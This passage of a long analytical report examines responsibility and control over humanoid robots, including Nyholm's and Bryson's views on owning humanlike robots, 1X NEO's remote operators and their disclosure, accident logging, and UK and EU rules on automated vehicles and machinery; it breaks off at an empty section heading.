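The man might say that the robot lied to him. The roboticists Mudry, Degallier and Billard would see this as an old habit of thought. In *On the influence of symbols and myths in the responsibility ascription problem*, they argue that Western stories about artificial people, from the golden servants of Hephaestus in the *Iliad* to Frankenstein's creature, have taught people to see life and judgement in anything that moves by itself. Some ancient priests built statues that could move an arm or make sounds. A priest would ask the statue questions and work the mechanism himself to produce the god's answers, so worshippers who held the statue responsible for its advice overlooked its operator.

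Mudry and colleagues think that such stories lead people to give robots a role that belongs to humans. They point out that when a dog hurts someone, people ask about the owner's responsibility and almost never about the dog's. Yet they considered a dog far more advanced than any robot of the time or of the following fifteen years. Robots have since learned to hold conversations, so the dog's advantage is less clear, but that does not show that a robot can deserve blame.

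They also discuss Matthias's example of a robot dog that adapts its own gait, starts running and knocks over a child. In their view, what matters is that the programmer left running as an option, not that the robot selected it. The creator is responsible for what the robot makes possible, and the user for how they use it. They draw on Marino and Tamburrini, who argued that responsibility requires less control than Matthias claims. Parents answer for young children they do not fully control, and the makers of a learning robot chose to give it its independence.

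This objection works well against anyone who blames a robot to spare the people behind it. It is weaker against Matthias, who never claimed that the robot was guilty and said that his problem concerns the human side of the relationship. A worry that resembles a myth can still be justified. The dog example also leaves room for a small responsibility gap, since the owner of a gentle, well-trained dog that bites without warning might owe the victim compensation without having done anything wrong.

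The point about leaving dangerous behaviour available is also easier to apply to a robot's movements than to its speech. A programmer can stop a robot from running near children, but nobody can list every harmful sentence, because the harm depends on who is speaking and what they know. "She's going to be fine" is harmless from a surgeon who has just finished a successful operation. A maker can keep a robot off certain subjects, but any robot free enough to comfort strangers in its own words will sometimes comfort them wrongly. The maker decides how much of that freedom to give the robot, and the hospital decides whether to let the robot talk to frightened relatives.

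## Whether full control over a humanlike robot is a good thing

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, raises the worry that complete control over a robot may itself be objectionable if the robot looks and behaves like a human being. He defines complete control as one person having every dimension of control to the full and in almost any circumstances. His "new control problem" is the question of when such control is unambiguously good. Discussions of operators and makers usually assume that more human control over a robot is better, and the familiar worry is that people will lose it. Alan Turing, in 1951, already expected machines to take control at some stage.

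### A wrong that needs no victim

Nyholm's argument has five steps:

1. It is bad in itself for one person to control another completely, as a slaveholder does.
2. A robot that looks and behaves like a human can symbolise a person, even if it feels nothing.
3. Complete control over such a robot can therefore symbolise one person's control over another.
4. Symbolising something deeply wrong can be objectionable too.
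5. Wanting complete control over a humanlike robot can therefore be objectionable, although nobody wrongs the robot.

He supports the fourth step by comparing control with violence. Beating a lifelike robot does not hurt it, but may glorify violence against people.

Other philosophers give robots a stronger moral standing. *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm et al., 2023) distinguishes the view that a robot could have a mind that matters morally from Danaher's view that a robot would have moral standing if it consistently behaved as if it had such a mind. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have humanlike minds, but his argument depends only on a resemblance to humans that designers can already produce.

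If robots were persons, the objection to controlling them would be more direct. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) sets three conditions for being a person: agency, self-awareness and the ability to understand what others think. It finds the evidence inconclusive on whether any current AI system meets them, but suggests that if one did, asking how humans can keep control of it might be untenable. According to *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), however, the philosopher Steve Petersen thinks it is permissible to create artificial persons whose strongest desire is to serve us.

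### Control as self-control

Nyholm contrasts control over other people with self-control, which many philosophers value for its own sake. Kant, for example, counted it as part of a person's inner worth. People also admire a gymnast's control over her body and a violinist's control over the instrument.

Control over some machines may belong in the same category. If a machine pursues only its user's goals, the user can be said to act through it, so controlling it is part of controlling one's own conduct. Losing control of it would be a little like getting drunk and losing control of a car. Nyholm extends the idea to groups, so a military unit that controls its robots shows a kind of collective self-control. The user does not have to steer every movement, so even the grasping arm in the kitchen could count as an extension of its operator.

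The symbolic objection and the comparison with self-control can both apply to the same robot, because the first depends on how human the robot seems and the second on whose goals it pursues. The roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro has built a robotic copy of himself, and Nyholm thinks Ishiguro's complete control over it might count as self-control because it represents him.

| Machine | Whom it resembles | Complete control over it, on Nyholm's view |
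|---|---|---|
| Software or a robot arm | Nobody | Good, if it extends the user's own agency |
| Tesla Bot, as announced in 2021 | Nobody in particular, with a human outline | Not very troubling, though the human form is unnecessary |
| ERICA | A lifelike but imaginary woman | Objectionable as a symbol |
| Ishiguro's copy of himself, under his control | Its controller | Possibly a form of self-control |
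| A copy of somebody else | A particular other person | Worse than with ERICA |

Whether full control over a robot is a good thing depends heavily on the robot's face, as the Tesla Bot and ERICA show. When Elon Musk presented the Tesla Bot, he said it would be friendly, weak enough for a person to overpower and slow enough to run away from. The robot had no face and no clear personality, so people could easily treat it as a tool. If engineers gave ERICA the same limits, her owner would have the same control over something that looks like a woman who cannot fight back or escape. Nyholm warns that control over the Tesla Bot would also become more contentious if later versions looked and acted more human. He allows that there are good reasons to make some robots look human, including Kaspar, which therapists use experimentally with autistic children.

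### How strong the objection is

Nyholm writes cautiously that control over a symbol of a person can be seen as negative, or "at the very least" as in poor taste. Poor taste gives a designer a reason to change the robot's appearance, but other people would have grounds to demand that change if such control were morally wrong.

Resemblance alone does not seem to make control wrong. A puppeteer has complete control over a figure with a human face, yet audiences do not take the show as a defence of slavery. Whether the control is wrong probably depends on the attitude it expresses. Someone who buys a lifelike android because they enjoy being obeyed comes much closer to endorsing control over people than a puppeteer does. The fourth step of the argument is therefore plausible for some owners and weak for others, even if their robots are identical.

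There is some evidence that human form changes what people think an act expresses. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), participants judged the abuse of three robots. They argued about property and whether the robot could feel when it was spider-like, but turned to what the abuse revealed about the person who committed it when the robot was a two-legged humanoid. This supports Nyholm's second step, but abuse is much easier to condemn than control, since pressing a stop button, for example, involves no violence.

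The objection can also rest on the owner's character. In *Robot Rights?* (2020), Birhane and van Dijk recall Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving electric shocks to a learner. The learner was an unharmed actor, but several participants were traumatised, and one checked the newspaper's death notices for fear of having killed him. Birhane and van Dijk reason that if people treat robots as slaves, the only possible victim is the person who becomes a slave owner, or perhaps society. This harm would be real, not only symbolic. However, Milgram's participants believed the learner was in pain, whereas an android's owner usually knows it is a machine, so the comparison fits best when the robot is lifelike enough to make its owner forget this.

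A critic has challenged Nyholm's first step, arguing that nobody really wants complete control. A jealous partner may want to decide whom the other person meets, but not how often they blink. Complete control would also defeat the purpose of a robot that can work by itself. The critic proposes speaking of "considerable control" instead, and points out that it is often acceptable over people. Parents have it over children and employers over staff, within limits set by their roles. An employer may check an employee's work but not interfere with their religion. If control over a humanoid is like an employer's, it need not symbolise anything wrong.

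The reply works well for control over tasks but less well for ownership, because the combined powers of a humanoid's owner and maker look more like slaveholding than management. The owner can sell the robot or switch it off, and the maker can change its goals overnight. An employee, by contrast, can resign, and an employer cannot rewrite what an employee wants.

Safety also limits how far the symbolic objection can justify giving up control. Nyholm accepts that losing control of a humanoid would be dangerous, and calls this conflict a dilemma. In the kitchen, at least, safety should clearly take priority, because preventing a scald matters more than avoiding a distasteful symbol. But safety does not always require complete obedience. Nyholm cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's example of a self-driving car that stops in the middle of a motorway because a passenger orders it to.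 A humanoid that refused such orders, like the guide dog in Mirsky's account of disobedient machines, would be safer and look less like a slave.

Nyholm recommends not building humanlike robots without a strong reason, or else controlling them in a way that acknowledges how wrong it would be to control real people like this. He does not suggest that anyone loosen their control over a humanoid. His argument is therefore mostly a criticism of the maker who gave the robot a humanlike face, and hardly affects the operator. Removing the face would remove most of the symbolism and leave the operator with as much control as before.

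### Robots as owned tools

Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, had already given similar design advice for a different reason. By "slaves" she meant "servants you own", and she made four claims:

- Having servants is good and useful, provided no one is dehumanised.
- A robot can be a servant without being a person.
- It is right and natural for people to own robots.
- It would be wrong to let people think that their robots are persons.

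Bryson is mainly concerned with what people lose when they treat robots as persons. They may give a machine time and affection that they could have given to other people, and blame it for decisions that humans made. She would divide the blame for damage caused by a robot between operator and manufacturer, much as Matthias does for ordinary machines. Automation can also lower the standard of care people expect from a company. For example, when a train misses its scheduled stop at an unstaffed station at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise and find the passengers a taxi to the airport.

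She argues that robot builders have a duty to prevent such confusion. In her view, they should avoid a human shape where possible, give owners access to the robot's program as well as its social side, and never make a robot that suffers. They should also mass-produce robots' bodies and continuously back up their memories elsewhere, so that nobody would hesitate to save a human rather than a robot from a burning building.

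Backups solve the problem of destroying a robot only if the robot is not conscious. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* describes Emma, an emulation of a human brain, and considers whether her developers could avoid wrongly destroying her by saving copies of her. It concludes that this would at best reduce one wrong while adding to another, since each copy might be someone the developers should not have created. Bryson would agree that nobody should build Emma, because she thinks it is wrong to make robots to which people would owe what they owe a person.

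Bryson offers a different metaphor for people who dislike the idea of owning a servant: a robot with no goals except its owner's is an extension of the owner. This is very close to Nyholm's comparison with self-control. Bryson and Nyholm disagree about an owner who knows that their lifelike android is a machine. Bryson objects to the human shape because it misleads people, so her objection has little force against this owner. Nyholm's objection still applies, because a symbol can be offensive even when it deceives nobody.

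Bryson relies partly on accurate public information to keep people from confusing robots with persons. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) questions whether information is enough, since people who know what a robot is may still not treat it accordingly. Bryson would probably answer that most people need only a general understanding. She notes that people who talk to their plants have neighbours who know that plants don't understand. If information fails, her advice on design becomes more important. Nyholm et al. think she would restrict research on social robots too much, and suggest systems that alert people to what each robot can do.

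### The virtuous servant owner

Navon (2021), in *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, accepts that robots are tools but argues that people should not treat them like toasters. Navon is writing about "mindless humanoids", robots that look and act somewhat human but have no consciousness. Kant thought that cruelty to animals makes people hard in their dealings with humans, and Navon expects cruelty to humanoids to have the same effect. Treating a humanoid as a friend is also risky, because its owner may come to prefer it to human friends, who take more effort.

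Navon's solution comes from the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides. The law of his time allowed an owner to work a heathen slave relentlessly, but Maimonides held that virtue demanded much more. He wrote that the owner should feed the slave before sitting down to eat, never disgrace the slave by hand or word, speak calmly and listen to complaints. Navon calls human slavery indefensible and adopts only these rules of conduct. In Navon's view, the owner of a humanoid should say "please" and "thank you" and should not shout at it or hit it, and the robot should calmly object to abuse.

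Navon also keeps the word "servant" because the discomfort it causes should remind people that the robot is a machine. If an owner's relationship with the humanoid were real, the owner would be a slaveholder, a thought people find repugnant. Birhane and van Dijk object that calling a robot a slave makes it seem more human. Navon replies that people humanise robots anyway, and that the discomfort is useful.

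*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (2025), which studied reactions to imagined robots that seem perfectly humanlike, gives this prediction some support. It concludes that people will deny such robots human attributes, partly to avoid the discomfort of using them for unsavoury tasks. But people who deny that a robot has a mind to avoid discomfort would do so whether or not it had one. The reaction Navon relies on would therefore be right about today's machines only because they happen to be mindless.

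The value of courtesy is also in dispute. According to Nyholm et al., the philosopher Robert Sparrow holds that cruelty to a robot can reflect badly on a person, but kindness to one cannot reflect well. Navon can accept this, since the purpose of saying "please" is to avoid bad habits, not to earn credit. Whether politeness to a robot affects how its owner treats people is an empirical question, and Navon's case for it rests on Kant and Maimonides, not experiments.

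### When a person is steering the humanoid

Nyholm and Navon do not apply their arguments to a humanoid that a hidden worker steers, and Bryson mentions teleoperated avatars but sets them aside. She calls them slaves in an extreme sense, because they do exactly what the people controlling them decide and have no motives of their own. Applying the three positions to the steered humanoid in the kitchen therefore requires analysis beyond what they wrote, and the answers differ for the operator and the householder.

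For the operator, control over the robot resembles control over one's own body. The robot's arms follow the operator's arms, and its movements serve the operator's purposes. If the robot's face symbolises anyone, it is most naturally the operator, much as Ishiguro's robotic copy of himself represents him. More control is better for the operator, as more control over the body is for a gymnast. The comparison weakens when software keeps the robot balanced or takes over grasping, since the operator may then feel an arm move in a way they did not intend.

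*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. The operator controls the robot's movements, while the householder who says "Make the tea, and hurry up" controls the task by giving orders to the operator. The householder is therefore directing a real person, so Nyholm's first step applies directly, without relying on symbolism.

Ordering tea from a remotely operated robot is no worse than ordering it from a waiter. Employers and customers may direct people within limits, as Nyholm's critic observed, but a householder who thinks the robot runs on software has no reason to respect those limits. They might make it stand in a corner for an hour, or insult it to see how it responds. Although on Bryson's view this would not wrong a machine, it could wrong the worker in the headset. The Barcelona experiment suggests that people could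 easily mistake a human-operated robot for one that runs on software.

Navon's manners would protect the worker better than Bryson's rule, since a "thank you" would reach someone who could appreciate it. But Navon calls the robot a servant to remind the owner that nobody is there, which would mislead the owner when a worker is controlling it. A semi-autonomous humanoid makes the problem harder, because control can pass from the software to a worker mid-task without any visible change. The householder would need to know when a person was listening, and the worker would need to be able to refuse an order.

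The comparison with self-control can also mislead the company that runs the robots into describing complete control over its fleet as the organisational self-control that Nyholm praises. When people steer the robots, controlling the fleet includes controlling these workers, whose working conditions matter equally whether or not the robots look human.

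## How makers set the terms of remote operation

1X, a Norwegian-American company, makes a humanoid called NEO for housework and employs people to steer it remotely when its software can't do a chore. Customers who use this service let a stranger look around their home and move things in it, on terms that 1X wrote. Those terms affect who is steering the robot when an accident happens, who allowed the operator to steer it, and what the operator can see.

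### Who can take control of NEO

Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, the launch announcement, listed what the robot would do by itself from the first day: open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. For chores it doesn't know, the owner can schedule a session with a "1X Expert", an employee who helps remotely. According to the product page, 1X's *NEO*, owners can also pilot the robot themselves. Three parties can therefore have control authority over the same pair of arms:

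| Who has control | How that party gets it | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| NEO's software | By default | Opening the door, fetching things |
| A 1X Expert | The owner schedules a session | Laundry and other chores the software doesn't know |
| The owner | The owner connects with an app and a VR headset | Steering the robot while away from home |

NEO owners schedule remote operation in advance, whereas in most research on shared control, control is transferred because something has gone wrong or is about to. According to Fortune (2025), customers choose a time and a list of chores in an app, and an operator then carries out the chores. The owner approves the session and the chores but not each movement, so someone who books "tidy the kitchen" hasn't approved a reach across the stove.

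Robozaps, a vendor's blog, says instead that NEO tries the chore first and an operator takes over if it gets stuck. 1X's own pages are better evidence, but the difference would matter to a household. Parents can keep a toddler out of the kitchen for an hour-long appointment, but if operators took over whenever the robot got stuck, a stranger could start moving its arms at any time the owner hadn't blocked.

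### What reporters saw

1X writes that an Expert will "guide" NEO or "remotely supervise its actions". But Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal, who tested NEO in October 2025, wrote that it had "a human puppet master, controlling it with a VR headset" (quoted in Daring Fireball, *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo*, 2025). According to Fortune (2026), NEO did none of the tasks in her test autonomously.

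NEO was also slow and unsteady. Gizmodo's *Neo Wants to Usher in the Era of ‘Robotics Slop’* reports that it took two minutes to fold a shirt, struggled with a refrigerator door and nearly toppled over while closing a dishwasher. Loading three items into the dishwasher took five minutes (DroneXL, 2025). The operator had a good connection during the demonstration. In the Journal's video, quoted in Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), the operator says they are "in a different room in the building". A customer's home might be a thousand kilometres from the operator and have worse wifi.

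Daring Fireball called NEO a scam and doubted that 1X would ever make it autonomous enough to be practical. The test shows only that in October 2025 NEO needed a person for ordinary chores and did them clumsily even then. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, told Engadget that teleoperators would do much of the work at first, according to DroneXL. The product page describes NEO as autonomous "by default". These statements could both be true if the software is in charge most of the day but a person does most of the chores that would justify the $20,000 price.

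Børnich also said in October 2025 that he hoped to ship a "mostly fully autonomous robot in 2026". The following April, 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) reported that customers had ordered 10,000 robots in five days, but that new units were going first to the company's own staff for testing at home. It still promised the first customer deliveries in 2026. In July, Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) expected NEO to reach American homes towards the end of the year, with operators steering it at first. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), from late October, announces in its headline that humanoids have reached people's flats, but its summary says only that NEO is on sale and that an operator in a VR headset controls it.

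1X's April update gives no figure for the share of work that NEO does by itself. Such a figure would need a careful definition, because the share of tasks can differ widely from the share of working time. If in one week NEO opens the door 50 times by itself, at ten seconds each, and an operator spends an hour guiding it through one load of laundry, it has done 98 per cent of its tasks autonomously, but these took only 12 per cent of its working time.

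### What the owner can restrict

Owners can limit when operators connect and what they do. They can also bar the robot from rooms such as bedrooms and bathrooms while it is under remote control, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*, and have people's faces blurred in the video. The Jerusalem Post reports that operators need the owner's approval before taking over.

1X sets some limits itself. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that Børnich has said NEO can't pick up anything very heavy, hot or sharp. That would stop it from lifting a pan of boiling water, but not from reaching past the pan for a cup, which is how the bystander in the kitchen got scalded.

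Privacy settings can also make the operator's job harder. An operator who sees only a blurred shape beside the stove may not be able to tell whether the person has noticed the robot's arm. If the arm hits a pan, the owner will have helped cause the accident by choosing a setting that 1X advertised as protection. 1X could reduce this risk by blurring only the operator's picture and letting software on the robot use the unblurred video to keep the arm away from people, which it can do without identifying them.

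Børnich presents privacy as a sliding scale, where NEO works better for owners who share more. He told the Journal that customers accept a "social contract", because 1X can't improve the product without their data. But in published answers to customers' questions, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X says owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO. These statements are consistent only if opting out means that 1X may not train software on the video. An operator would still see the video, since they have to see the dishwasher to load it.

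The documents that early customers accepted leave most of this out. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) restrict NEO to personal, domestic use but don't mention remote operation. For the pre-order, they limit the company's total liability, including for negligence, to the $200 deposit. Customers see the Terms of Sale only when 1X invites them to buy, and have 14 days from the invitation to cancel and get the deposit back. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before the launch, covers names, payments and website visits in some detail, but not pictures or sound from inside a home. Someone who put down a deposit that week therefore accepted both documents without learning from either that an employee might look through the robot's cameras.

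### Why other makers use remote operators

The fullest defence of teleoperation is *AI Robotics and the Case for Teleoperation*, by the humanoid maker Sanctuary AI. The company says outright that people are steering its robots in most of the videos in its series "Robots Doing Stuff". It gives two reasons for using teleoperation. First, a robot learns to handle objects from many examples, and a person working through the robot's own hands produces examples that include touch as well as sight. A glass and a plastic cup, for instance, can look the same but need different grips. Second, teleoperation tests the hardware, because there is no point in training software to pick up a glass if the robot's fingers can't hold one.

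Both reasons are sound, and 1X shares the first. Sanctuary also argues that asking whether a robot is autonomous "misses the bigger picture". That may be true for an engineer who wants training data, but a viewer deciding whether to buy the robot or stand next to it has good reason to ask.

At an event near Los Angeles in October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids mingled with guests, chatted and served drinks. Press reports later established that people had controlled some of what the robots did. In one guest's video, the voice coming from a robot acknowledged that a human was helping. Many guests probably didn't know they were talking to an operator, whereas NEO's owners book theirs. Tesla hasn't yet delivered Optimus to customers. Elon Musk now expects deliveries in late 2027 and blames the delay on the robot's hands, durability and AI, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus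 deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*.

Figure, an American maker, advertises autonomy and publishes a measure of it. In September 2026 it tested its software in 30 homes where the robot had never been. Token Runner reports that the robot succeeded in 56 per cent of attempts with software trained on videos of people, and in 9 per cent without that training. If a person had to step in for safety, Figure stopped the attempt and counted it as a failure. This rule keeps human rescues from counting as the robot's successes. It also means that someone was watching, and a robot that fails in 44 per cent of attempts would still need that person in a customer's home.

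Safety is a third reason for keeping people involved. The chief executive of Zeroth, another robot maker, told The Verge in January 2026 that home robots would need teleoperation for safety. But an operator who connects only by appointment can't prevent accidents between appointments.

### A steered humanoid on a building site

Outside researchers have begun to measure how well a person can work through a humanoid. For *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction*, Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues (2026) used a Unitree G1 on an active construction site. This is the child-sized model that Li and colleagues filmed. The operator sat at a workstation and wore a headset that tracked the head and hands. The robot's camera turned with the operator's head, and the robot's arms and fingers followed the operator's. The operator set the walking speed and direction with two foot pedals, and software computed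 the leg movements.

Two people, one of whom had used virtual reality before, operated the robot. Each made ten attempts at two tasks. In one, the robot had to pick up a misplaced tool, walk about four metres and put it in a bin. In the other, it had to grip a paint roller and cover at least 90 per cent of a sheet of paper.

| Task | Operator | Successes | Average time with the robot | Average time by hand |
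|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a tool | New to VR | 10 of 10 | 83 s | 5 s |
| Moving a tool | Experienced | 10 of 10 | 62 s | 3 s |
| Painting | New to VR | 8 of 10 | 169 s | 40 s |
| Painting | Experienced | 8 of 10 | 129 s | 53 s |

Moving a tool remotely took about 18 times as long as moving it by hand, and painting took about three times as long. Ali Pour and colleagues attribute the gap to walking and repositioning, which the painting task hardly required. Most of the painting failures came from a poor grip on the roller. The motors also overheated in long sessions, which would be a problem in an eight-hour shift.

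Twenty successes in twenty attempts don't establish that the robot is reliable, because a robot that failed one time in seven would still have a run like that about 5 per cent of the time. The study had only two operators, so it can't show how much success depends on the person. Ali Pour and colleagues chose tasks within the robot's strength and grip, and a construction company partly funded the work. The study does show that a seated person can do simple jobs through a humanoid on a real site, but it gives little reason to think that this would save money. At $20 an hour, the operator's time costs 40 cents for each tool moved, compared with about 2 cents for a worker on the spot. The case for using a humanoid this way is stronger where the work is dangerous.

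### Whether videos say who is in control

Most people know these robots only from videos, and viewers of short clips can't reliably tell a hidden operator from software. They depend on the maker to tell them. In October 2026, Token Runner, a website about AI, looked at ten makers' videos and recorded whether each video, or the maker's page about it, stated that the robot was autonomous:

- Three did, all from Figure.
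- One, from the Chinese maker AGIBOT, was partly labelled.
- Five gave no indication. Three of these came from Boston Dynamics, and one each from Unitree and UBTECH.
- One, from 1X, went unchecked because it had no captions to read.

Token Runner's conclusion that none of the ten says when a person is steering is slightly too strong, because Token Runner didn't check the 1X video. According to the reviewer Marques Brownlee, 1X labeled two scenes as autonomous, in which NEO gets the door and puts away dishes. Børnich confirmed that everything in the video with on-screen text from the robot's planning software was "100% autonomous". An attentive viewer could work out that the other scenes might not be. But most people probably don't watch advertisements that closely, and 1X's post of the video on X had 69 million impressions and no label in its text.

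Ten videos from six makers are too few to show how often the industry labels its demonstrations. The count also relies on the makers' own labels, and a label reading "autonomous" doesn't prove that nobody was steering. The same maker can label one video and not the next. Unitree marked a post in September as "Fully Autonomous", but its H2-X robot launch a few weeks later, which had 14.7 million impressions, carried no such label.

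A missing label doesn't mean a person was steering, either, because the robot might have been replaying fixed movements, as the dancing humanoid in the California restaurant was. 1X's July 2026 video of NEO's new hands appears to mix the two. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026), citing WIRED, reports that some of the movements were pre-programmed or remotely controlled. A useful label would therefore need at least three options ("steered by a person", "pre-programmed" and "chosen by software") and would have to change from scene to scene. 1X's on-screen text already does part of this.

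NEO could carry such a label on its body. The lighted rings at its ears show its "state and status (battery, attention, etc.)", according to the product page. If they also changed colour whenever a person took control, everyone in the room would know, including guests who had never opened the app.

### The people in the headsets

NEO's remote operators are "1X employees physically present in the USA", according to the company's website, which Gizmodo quotes. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* places them at 1X's headquarters in California. Robozaps adds that they pass background checks and sign confidentiality agreements, though a vendor's blog is weak evidence for that. Because 1X employs these operators, it can't blame an outside contractor if one of them breaks a vase. Owners can also pilot NEO themselves, for example from a hotel room, in which case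 the owner is the operator.

Børnich told the Journal that NEO is safer than hiring a cleaner. Gizmodo replied that customers can vet a cleaner themselves and that cleaners don't wear cameras. Customers would have more reason to trust an operator if they could request the same one each week, as many do with cleaners.

The published terms hardly mention operators' interests. The pre-order terms and the launch announcement set out what customers can request, but not what an Expert may refuse. The ban on hot and sharp objects gives operators one firm basis for refusing, but it doesn't cover a customer who shouts abuse at the robot or an instruction to search a teenager's drawers. An operator who sees a child with bruises would also need to know whether a confidentiality agreement allows them to tell anyone.

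Wage costs may put operators under pressure. Live in the Future, a blog, assumes a wage of $20 an hour and calculates that about 49 minutes of operator time a day would use up the whole $499 monthly subscription. At the speed Stern saw, that is enough time to load about 30 items into a dishwasher. If each of 10,000 robots used an hour of operator time a day, wages would total $73 million a year, against $59.9 million in subscriptions. The estimate leaves out customers who buy NEO outright, and many subscribers might book less time. Still, it explains why a maker would want software to take over quickly. Until then, the maker could ask operators to hurry or to watch several robots at once.

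The Robot Report suggests that 1X should embrace teleoperation and sell NEO as a way for people to work remotely in homes, hotels and care facilities. It also suggests that the company disclose when a person is in control and keep operators anonymous. Without anonymity, an angry customer might track an operator down. But if nobody can identify the operator, there is no way to ask them what happened. The employer could show customers only an operator's number and keep the name on file for investigators.

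### What the records would show

If NEO drops a glass during a session the owner booked, the Expert may have let go too early, the software controlling the fingers may have misjudged the grip, or the owner may have connected from a phone and interrupted.

Ali Pour and colleagues' system keeps a synchronised log of the camera picture, touch readings, the state of each motor, the commands to the motors, and the speed and direction that the operator set with the pedals. If the robot fell over while walking, an investigator could compare what the operator asked for with what the software did with the legs. The log would be less helpful if an arm hit someone, because the published list includes the commands that reached the motors but not the movements of the operator's hands. The list also doesn't include a record of who was in control. This was unnecessary in the study because the same person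 steered throughout each session, but with NEO it would be the most important entry.

The researchers designed their log to train software, and 1X seems to have the same purpose in mind. Open Forum's *The washingbot diaries* notes that 1X records remote sessions for future learning. Besides the record of control changes that *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends, a log for accidents would need to show:

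- which operator was connected, and how many other robots they were handling;
- the delay on the connection;
- which parts of the picture were blurred.

1X would hold the record of who was steering, even though it could be at fault as the robot's maker or as the operator's employer. Its 2025 privacy policy offers customers a copy of their personal information where the law gives them a right to it, but it is unclear whether that would include this record. If 1X deletes the recordings of owners who opt out, those owners will have less evidence when something breaks because they protected their privacy. 1X could avoid this by keeping a short control log, separate from the training video, that lists times, commands and operator numbers without any pictures of the home.

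## How standards, regulators and courts divide duties and liability

Laws assign responsibility for robots at two stages. Before anyone uses a robot, standards and regulations set duties, such as a maker's duty to fit a stop button. After someone gets hurt, courts decide who pays and, occasionally, whom to punish. A maker that met all these duties may still have to pay for an injury.

The word "operator" changes meaning from one law to another, and its meaning in two EU laws is broader than the everyday one. In the AI Act, it covers both the companies that supply an AI system and the organisations that use it. In the machinery law, it covers anyone who installs, runs, adjusts, cleans, repairs or moves a machine, so a person who cleans a humanoid is an operator.

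### What the law of driverless cars settles in advance

Cars have the most developed rules on passing control between person and machine. SAE International, an engineering association, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, in its standard J3016. At Level 2, the car steers and manages its speed while the driver constantly watches the road. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, but the person must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car can reach a safe stop without help. The maker assigns the level based on what the feature is designed to do, so a Level 2 car remains at Level 2 even if its driver falls asleep.

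The J3016 levels create no legal duties unless a law adopts them. J3016 also treats remote driving as driving by a human, so an engineer might classify the steered humanoid in the kitchen as human-operated.

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes the moment when a car takes over legally significant. A car needs official authorisation, which must identify the features that make it self-driving. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the authorisation must also state how each feature is switched on and off, where and in what circumstances it may be used, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge". A user-in-charge is a person in the car who could take control but isn't controlling it while the feature is on.

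The user-in-charge isn't criminally liable for how the car drives. If the car runs a red light, the "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* describes this entity as a new legal actor, and it may be the manufacturer. Among other exceptions, the user-in-charge loses this protection if the car demands that they take over and the time allowed runs out. They also keep a driver's other duties, such as having insurance.

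The Act also treats compensation separately from blame. Under a 2018 law, insurers compensate the victims of automated vehicles, so an injured person does not have to wait for a court to decide whether the software or its maker was at fault. The 2024 Act adds offences for marketing driver assistance as self-driving. These offences would not cover a maker's video of a humanoid that fails to disclose that a person is controlling it.

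Much of this is not yet in practice. Carrilho, who summarised the Act in September 2026, reports that the government aims to implement it fully in 2027. The Act covers only road vehicles. A similar law for the self-directed humanoid would require someone to decide, before the robot went on sale, whether the person with the stop button is in charge while it reaches across a stove, and how many seconds that person has to respond.

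### The EU's rules for machines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements that a maker must meet before selling a machine. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. The maker must first assess the risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Most requirements apply only if the machine presents the hazard they address, whether or not it resembles a person.

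Several requirements bear on the kitchen accident:

- The maker must guard against injury from hot materials and against the machine dropping or throwing anything it holds.
- A lost wireless connection must not create a hazard.
- From each control position, an operator must be able to check that nobody is in the danger zone, or the machine must not start while someone is there. Failing both, it must give a warning that leaves people time to move away.
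- If a machine has several control positions, using one must block the others, apart from the stop controls.
- An emergency stop must act as fast as possible without adding new risks, and it may only back up other protection, never replace it.

The rule on emergency stops would prevent a maker from relying on an operator with a stop button as the main protection against scalds. The regulation also directs makers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", and supervising the self-directed humanoid all day is close to that kind of work.

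If a machine's modes need different protective measures, EU rules require a selector that locks in each position or another way to restrict some functions to certain people. A locked selector would make it harder to start the wrong dance mode by accident, as reportedly happened at the restaurant in California, where the EU rules don't apply.

Extra duties apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that work at varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Where relevant, the maker must adapt it to respond suitably to people, for example through words, gestures or facial expressions, and to tell operators what it is going to do and why. The EU therefore asks for some human-like behaviour as a safety measure, which a bare robot arm could provide by announcing "reaching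 left, over the pan".

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A robot that keeps learning after it is sold surely qualifies, but it is less clear whether the term covers a robot whose maker trained the software and then froze it before sale.

Makers of autonomous mobile machines may also provide a supervisory function. If they do, the machine must send information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop and restart it, according to *The new machinery regulation is published* by CEMA, the farm-machinery industry's association.

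A humanoid sold to households may fall outside all of these rules. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment already cover them. A humanoid with wifi that loads a dishwasher at home might count as a household appliance, but the same robot in a restaurant would not. That would be odd, because families include children and have no safety officer.

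### Human oversight after the 2026 amendment

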